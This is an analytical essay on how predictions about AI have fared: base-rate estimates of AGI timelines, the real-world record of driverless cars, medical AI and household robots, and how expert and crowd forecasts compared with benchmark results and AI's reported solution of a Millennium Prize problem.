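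The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Suppose that in 2000 half of all forecasters expected human-level AI in ten years and half expected it in forty. By 2026 only the ten-year predictions could have failed, so all the failed predictions would be short-term ones, whatever people believe now. AI Impacts argues that this bias undermines the inference that new predictions will fail because old ones did.

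Always predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away can be reasonable. Someone who believed that each year had a 3.4% chance of bringing it would always see about a 50% chance of its arriving within 20 years. But if the years kept passing without success, that person should lower the 3.4% estimate.

### What 70 years without success imply

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to calculate how far to lower such a chance. If something has failed *n* times in a row, and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) that it will succeed next time. Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

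If each year since 1956 counts as one failed attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success next year is 1 in 72. The chance of another failure is 71/72, the year after that it is 72/73, and so on. The chance of failing for 30 more years is therefore:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 100/101 = 71/101, or about 70%

An observer who knew only that researchers had failed for 70 years should still give AGI about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2056. Even that observer would be wrong to rule it out.

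Davidson thinks the rule gives too high a chance, because it assumes an even chance of success in the very first year of research, which even Simon did not claim. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in *X*, it falls to 1 in (*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. Davidson favours a value of *X* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice. The choice matters more than the 70 years of failure do:

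| Assumed chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within 30 years, judged at the start in 1956 | Chance within the next 30 years, judged after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 97% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 9% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The failures should drastically change the view of anyone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy, as Simon and Good nearly did, but they should change very little for someone who always expected it to take centuries. A sceptic who puts the chance at 3% cannot get that figure from the broken promises alone, and must already have thought the problem extremely hard before anyone tried to solve it.

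Counting years also treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Suppose we instead count each year of one researcher's work as an attempt. If researchers do as much work in the next 30 years as they did in the past 70, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of success. If they do four times as much, it gives 80%. These figures still depend on the rule's high starting chance and assume that an extra year of work is as useful in a crowded field as in a new one.

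Davidson's version more cautiously assumes that equal percentage increases in total effort count as equal attempts, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1 million to 1.01 million. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted the computing power used to develop AI. The last two are higher because he expected both inputs to grow quickly. After combining several versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

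These calculations all leave out how close researchers have come. They would give the same answer if the best translation program in 2026 still had 250 words and six rules. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust for other evidence, and recent progress is a reason to adjust it upwards. The old failures justify doubt about confidently predicted dates, but anyone who expects another thirty years of failure needs an argument about current systems, such as Marcus's point about checking answers.

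## Driverless cars, medical diagnosis and household robots

In 2012 deep networks overtook older programs at labelling photographs, and a new round of promises followed. A program that could recognise a cat might also learn to recognise a pedestrian, a tumour or a dirty plate. Companies and researchers predicted when self-driving cars, automated diagnosis and household robots would arrive, and most of those dates have passed. The technology was much the same as what people use today, so these delays are better evidence than the failures of the 1950s of what could hold it back next.

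### What carmakers promised

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined he wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford promised taxis without steering wheels by 2021, and the president of Lyft expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by then. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

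Brin's prediction came closest. In October 2020, three years after his date, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Ford gave up on its system in 2022. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026. Musk had predicted about 770 times as many for 2020.

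Brooks recalls that people first imagined a self-driving car as a family car that could take its owner anywhere, whereas "self-driving" now usually refers to a taxi service. Tesla says its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, may reach private buyers by the end of 2026. But Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those buyers would not be able to use it.

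The early forecasters had seen cars drive themselves well in demonstrations, but underestimated how much harder it is to run a safe service. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles. A car that crashed 100 times as often would still have about a two in three chance of completing a 1,000-mile test without a crash. Engineers therefore needed millions of miles to find the rare situations that their software handled badly. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million.

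### Waymo and its rivals in 2026

In February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and by late October it operated in 15 cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Popa (2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*) used Las Vegas as an example of how fast the company was expanding in September. In October, Waymo let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa book a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It has about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and plans to increase that number fivefold (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

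Even so, Waymo is behind schedule. In February it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, but by late October it had added about nine. Its London service was due in September, but it had no permit by the middle of that month.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the detailed figures that California requires robotaxi companies to file. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at its previous peak in April. From July to September its cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for almost 48% of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas.

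Waymo still appears to lose a lot of money. The Alphabet division that contains it took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, though both figures include other businesses. Investors are clearly paying for expansion rather than collecting profits. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

Its rivals are much smaller. General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had hit her, and Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox had small service areas in two cities in 2025. By July 2026 it had expanded in San Francisco, but Brooks still did not consider it really available to the public.

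Tesla's progress is harder to assess. It began giving rides in Austin in June 2025 with a human supervisor in each car. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that all its taxis had a human driver either inside or in a car following behind. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) says Tesla was reporting 380,000 "unsupervised" miles by then and more than a million by 3 September. Both accounts may be true, because Tesla counts miles without a safety monitor in the vehicle, which would allow for a following car. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) found that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

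In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not say how many a person had supervised. Even if only a small share were unsupervised, the recent growth weakens Brooks's January forecast that only Waymo and Zoox matter in the United States.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer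 Serious Crashes* (2026).

A company has an interest in such numbers, so an independent comparison is more persuasive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, published one in July 2026. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while many drivers never report theirs. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

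TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

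A Chinese summary of the study, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), lists several complications. Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, though it had driven few miles there. A larger share of its crashes happened in the dark. Its cars stayed off freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the human figures included them, so the comparison is biased against Waymo. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there were fewer people to injure. This should affect Waymo's claims about injuries more than the institute's count of crashes.

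Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. One fatal crash more or fewer would completely change the result. The evidence on ordinary crashes is already good, though, and California's latest figures support it. Waymo's collisions there, including the slightest contact, fell from 291 to 201 in a quarter while its mileage rose.

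### Whether a car that asks for help is driverless

Brooks thinks Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised, because three groups of people help its cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, who find jobs through an app called Honk, earn around $20 for minor help such as closing a door a passenger left open.

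Waymo answers that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. The software steers and brakes throughout, and it can reject the staff's suggestions. A taxi driver who phones the office about a closed road is still driving the taxi, and by the same reasoning the software is driving the Waymo.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make money. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. If each case took five minutes, the staff would have spent about 147 hours a day on them. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed about 24,000 hours a day to cover the same distance, so remote staff would have worked less than 1% of the hours that drivers would have. The true share is higher, because the count leaves out cleaners and gig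 workers, and perhaps questions that cars send while moving. Still, on these figures the wages of remote staff look like a smaller problem than empty miles and the cost of the fleet.

Staff who can easily handle requests for help on an average day can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked staff to confirm that this was safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked junctions. If 1,000 cars driving at 15 miles an hour each ask for help every 200 miles, staff get about 75 requests an hour. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, they get 12,000 an hour.

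Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they would request human checks less often. Brooks sees this as removing a safety check because the company had too few people to support it. He also worries about an earthquake, which might cut off the phone network as well as the power. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months from May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused a traffic jam lasting hours near the Golden Gate Bridge.

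A car can fairly be called "driverless" when nobody steers it or makes split-second decisions for it, but the service still depends on people. Brooks contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, which have no remote operators. Those robots still rely on nearby workers, who can grab them by a handlebar and redirect them. People in 15 cities have the driverless taxis they were promised, but not cars that can handle anything on their own.

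### Watson and cancer

IBM's Watson, a program that answered questions in ordinary English, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM soon presented it as a future adviser to doctors. In October 2013 the company and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that they would use Watson in a campaign to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. An audit by the University of Texas later found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on the project, which never got beyond testing. Meanwhile, the hospital had switched to a new electronic records system that did not work with Watson.

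IBM developed another version, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. The program ranked possible treatments based on details of a patient's cancer. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, the program suggested a drug for a hypothetical lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against its use in such patients. Sloan Kettering said the case was part of testing.

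The documents also showed that its developers had trained the program mainly on cases that a few doctors had invented, rather than on the records of real patients and what happened to them. It could therefore learn which treatments those doctors preferred, but not which ones kept people alive longer.

The usual way of evaluating Watson had the same flaw. At a hospital in Bangalore, its advice matched that of the local cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But a hospital gains little from a program that repeats what its specialists already think. The cases where they disagreed are more informative, and an agreement rate doesn't show which side was right in those cases. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in January 2022.

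Current language models read medical notes far better than Watson did, so Watson's technical failings are weak evidence about these models. But hospitals still keep records in incompatible systems, and the results of cancer treatment still take years to appear, both of which were problems for Watson too.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built the network that won the 2012 image-labelling contest, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

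American hospitals did the opposite of what he advised. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals found vacancies unusually hard to fill. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training people in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have begun to run out around 2021, with no machine to replace them.

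Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence has some merit, since American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But most of them look for one thing, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Many also do worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data.

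Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and much of the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If software halved their reading time, it would free 18% of their working day and let the same number of radiologists handle about 22% more patients. If demand for scans grew by 3% a year, it would absorb that gain in less than seven years. Cheaper and faster scans may also increase demand.

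The best recent evidence that AI helps comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software first scored the scans of a randomly chosen half for risk. One radiologist then read most of those scans and two read the ones with the highest scores, with the software's marks to guide them. This group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Older detection software spread through American clinics without comparable results and did not improve accuracy.

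American clinics usually pay only one radiologist to read each scan, so the same software would save much less there unless regulators and insurers let it clear some scans by itself. Hinton's forecast failed partly because he assumed a radiologist's job was only to read scans, but regulators' and insurers' rules would have slowed the adoption of even a program that read every scan perfectly.

### Diagnosing patients on paper

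Language models can do more of a doctor's work than software that reads scans can. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Both the system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

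Microsoft had explained the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper on an earlier version. The doctor or the program first saw a short description of a patient. A separate language model, which had the full case file, answered questions and supplied test results, each at a price. MAI-DxO had a language model play five roles. One kept a ranked list of possible diseases, another chose tests, and a third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth tracked the cost, and a fifth checked for mistakes.

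The doctors in that first study scored only 20%, but they could not look anything up, and critics objected that no real doctor works that way. The doctors in the 2026 study had reference materials, which may explain part of their better score, and the system still beat them easily. The comparison remains somewhat unfair because generalists would normally send such patients to a specialist. But few specialists would know all the diseases in such a varied set of cases, and many patients wait months to see one. The emergency cases, where the system's lead was 33 percentage points instead of 47, are more useful evidence for everyday medicine.

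Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Journals publish cases that somebody eventually solved, so every patient has a disease and the file contains the clues. In ordinary practice, many patients have nothing serious. A program that looks for rare diseases might do well on the journal's cases but send many healthy people for biopsies, and testing it on those cases wouldn't show how often that would happen. In the 2025 version, when someone ordered a test that the original doctors had not, the second model made up a plausible result. The simulation also didn't require anyone to persuade a frightened patient to have the test, or to notice that he was short of breath as he walked in.

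Patients also describe their own symptoms badly. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models as chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. They left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test in which another computer supplies the symptoms would not detect this problem.

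Trials in real clinics give smaller effects. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits in 2025. Half the clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report that they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so the study might have missed a benefit to the few who were seriously ill.

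### Prescribing without a doctor

A pilot in Utah goes further and reduces the doctor's role in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that Nolla Health began using AI in October to prescribe acne treatments. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar products. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI can already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state.

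This checking has to cover more patients to rule out rarer mistakes. If the rate of harmful mistakes were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients. A perfect record over 100 patients therefore suggests that the rate is below about 3%, and a perfect record over 500 suggests that it is below about 0.6%. Those limits are reasonable for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage. For a blood thinner, a mistake that killed one patient in 1,000 would be unacceptable, and checking 500 patients would probably not reveal it.

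Waymo followed a similar path, with safety drivers at first and remote help later. Its cars had to drive tens of millions of miles before outsiders could measure their crash rate well. Medical AI that works alone is at a much earlier stage. The law also limits who may prescribe, so even a very accurate system needs permission, one state and one group of drugs at a time.

### What robots can do at home

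One kind of household robot has already succeeded. A company that Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, most of which vacuum floors. The promises of the past decade were much more ambitious. In 2015 a Japanese company, Seven Dreamers, showed Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized machine that used image recognition and robot arms to fold clothes. It took five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt. The company planned to start selling it in 2017 but went bankrupt in 2019.

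Musk announced a humanoid robot, later named Optimus, in 2021, and imagined telling it to go to the shop for groceries. In April 2024 he thought Tesla might be able to sell it to outsiders by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date for public sales to the end of 2027. According to Brooks, the head of another humanoid company predicted that 10% of American households will have one of its robots by 2030.

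That would be about 13 million robots. Brooks says such growth would be many orders of magnitude faster than any earlier technology's. This is an exaggeration in terms of the number of machines, because his own company has sold an average of more than two million cleaning robots a year since 2002. His objection is much stronger about usefulness. The first robot vacuum cleaner did a household chore from the day it went on sale, but Brooks had seen no humanoid do any practical work by the start of 2026.

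Brooks gives several reasons to distrust companies' robot videos and live demonstrations. A robot in a video may be repeating a fixed dance in a room where nothing else moves. The homes in the videos are sets with wide, clear paths and no people. When visitors watch in person, a hidden operator controls the robot's hands. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter.

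Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, has done part of this. In 2025 its π0.5 model controlled wheeled robots that put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots had simple grippers, made mistakes and could not climb stairs, so they fall short of Brooks's standard. But they are evidence that a robot can apply its training in a new kitchen, which was the hardest part for earlier robots.

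Companies are using people to do what their machines can't yet do alone. The robot maker 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Brooks notes that every plan he knows of for humanoids in customers' homes involves such an operator. A Waymo car needs a few minutes of help every couple of hundred miles, whereas a person steering a robot through the washing-up has to work for the whole job. The operator, a stranger to the customer, can also see inside the home. The recordings may help train the robot to work alone, which is how the companies justify the arrangement.

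### Touch, falls and the makers' reply

Brooks doubts that today's training methods will produce skilful robot hands within ten years. Many developers train robots on film of people doing chores, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Someone picking up an egg tightens their grip slightly when they feel the shell begin to slip, and a camera records almost none of this. In an essay of September 2025, Brooks pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He also described an experiment in which a person lit a match in about seven seconds, then took about four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, even though she could still see and move her fingers normally.

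He concludes that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He also argues, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

Some manufacturers have responded by adding touch sensors. Figure, an American company, put them in the fingertips of the robot it announced in October 2025, and said they could detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paper clip. Others expect cameras and measurements from the motors to be enough, since surgeons can operate through instruments that give them little sense of touch. But those surgeons first learned about soft tissue with their own hands. Sensors can collect the data that Brooks thinks is missing, but companies have to record it one movement at a time because the internet has far less touch data than text and film.

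Other makers largely agree with him. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which several company leaders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Smartphones later succeeded at much of what the Newton had attempted, so the comparison also gives some reason for hope.

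Walking is a separate problem. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid without power falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its shape multiplies its mass by about eight, so it hits much harder. Many companies now make light humanoids, which are safer but too weak to help an old person out of bed, one of the main jobs people want them for. Brooks expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels and grippers instead of legs and hands, but still to be called humanoids, just as self-driving cars kept their name.

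### The factory trial

Robots do better in factories, which are easier to work in than homes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Humanoids have now done practical work as well as dancing on stage.

Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on who deals with the other 4%. Suppose a robot handles 120 parts an hour and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. The robot fails about five times an hour and takes up almost ten minutes of the worker's time, so one person could look after six robots at most. At 99.5% success, the same person could look after about 50. The last few percentage points can therefore matter more to the factory's costs than all the earlier progress.

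The trial does little to settle the argument about touch. Car parts are mostly rigid, and factory staff know in advance which ones will arrive and where. Picking them up requires much less skill than finding a key at the bottom of a bag or pulling a wet jumper off a child. A home also has no technician standing by. Brooks would need to change his mind if a robot could handle soft or hidden objects that were new to it, at a useful speed, for weeks, in houses that its makers had not prepared.

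| | Driverless cars | Medical diagnosis | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Taxis without drivers in parts of 15 American cities | Beats generalist doctors on simulated cases | Vacuuming, and some tidying in tests |
| Reliability | Fewer crashes than people, with remote help about every 200 miles | Largely unproven without a doctor | 96% in a factory trial, with no comparable figure for homes |
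| Adoption | About 357,000 rides a week in California | Widespread as an aid, rare without a doctor | Tens of millions of cleaning robots, very few humanoids |
| Economic effect | Small, and apparently loss-making | Less reading in Swedish screening, but radiologists are still in demand | Small beyond cleaning floors |
| Delay | Three years for Brin's promise of public use, more than six so far for Musk's million robotaxis | Five years so far on Hinton's first date, while his ten-year limit has just passed | About two years on Musk's 2024 estimate, if Tesla meets its new date |

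## How the forecasts of the past ten years turned out

Most predicted dates for driverless cars, automated radiology and household robots were too early. People who forecast AI's progress in mathematics and language usually underestimated it. Many of them gave exact years or probabilities, so their errors are measurable.

### The researchers' milestones of 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 researchers, 352 replied, and each gave forecasts for a random selection of the milestones.

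Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly* that by 2023, six milestones had arrived earlier than the researchers' median forecast and six were late. Only one fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that a program would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but none had.

The result depends partly on how one combines the answers. Alexander used the median date for school essays, 2023, which was exactly right. Grace and colleagues got 2026 from the same survey by averaging the researchers' probabilities across two ways of asking the question.

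Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all before the median forecast. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

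Alexander suspects that people have a sense of how many years away a hard but possible task should sound, and give roughly that number whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, whereas a stable forecast would have kept the same date. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because several milestones happened to be about that far away.

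Both groups were furthest off on mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. In 2022 they moved the date up to 2037, but AI was doing it by 2026. They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold it as well as the best people by about 2021.

### Prize money for predicting test scores

In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley offered forecasters $5,000 in prizes for predicting progress on each of four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems that the group had published. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. The best score on the first of those dates was 50.3%.

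That record came from a single model, which raised the score from about 7% on the day the forecast fell due. Had the forecast been checked a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 is a fairer test, and AI reached the predicted score three years early. The group had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from a second team with a strong track record, which gave about a one in four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

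The forecasters in this early contest also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They expected models to score 57%, but the models scored about 68%. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on robustness, which was measured by how well models recognised images subtly altered to fool them.

Forecasters improved with practice. In July 2022 the head of the Berkeley group published a forecast of the record score on MATH for the following June, and the crowd on Metaculus gave a similar one. The record that June was 69.6%, close to the middle of both forecasts.

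### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts in 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. On AI, both groups gave low odds to what happened:

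| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters would have given all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening, and the specialists about 1 in 500. But all four resulted from better language models, so the forecasters' error is closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

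The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 10,000. So a general distrust of technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI. Hydrogen plants, like robotaxis, need sites, permits and customers, while a company can raise a test score by training one new model.

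Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. However, the typical participant did no better than the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could score well overall and still miss the few big surprises.

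### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

By 2025 forecasters had seen these results and could have corrected for them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) assembled 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, to answer monthly questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 of them made in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

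Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them, a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, they would have had about a 9% chance of solving another by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts gave AI about the same chances for 2027 and 2030.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which came on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. Scientific American confirms that the solution solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it.

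Several experts had a partial excuse for giving low odds for 2027 and 2030. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and they thought this delay would make those dates almost impossible. Others were wrong about the mathematics, arguing that such problems need deep new concepts, which language models could not supply without a new design. In June 2025 the institute's own president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

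Large surveys of researchers were further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat. Todd reports that respondents to a December 2024 survey expected it in about 2054, so researchers' forecasts had moved later less than two years before AI solved one. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he had given only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

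### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen by the end of that year, and 421 replied, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect very fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with events:

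| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

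The starting scores include those of o3, an OpenAI model that some participants did not know about when they answered. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. On programming, participants expected scores to rise by 16 percentage points, reasonably arguing that companies were training their models to do well on that test, but scores rose by 9. On cybersecurity, they expected a rise of 27 points, and the actual rise was 47. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might alarm regulators.

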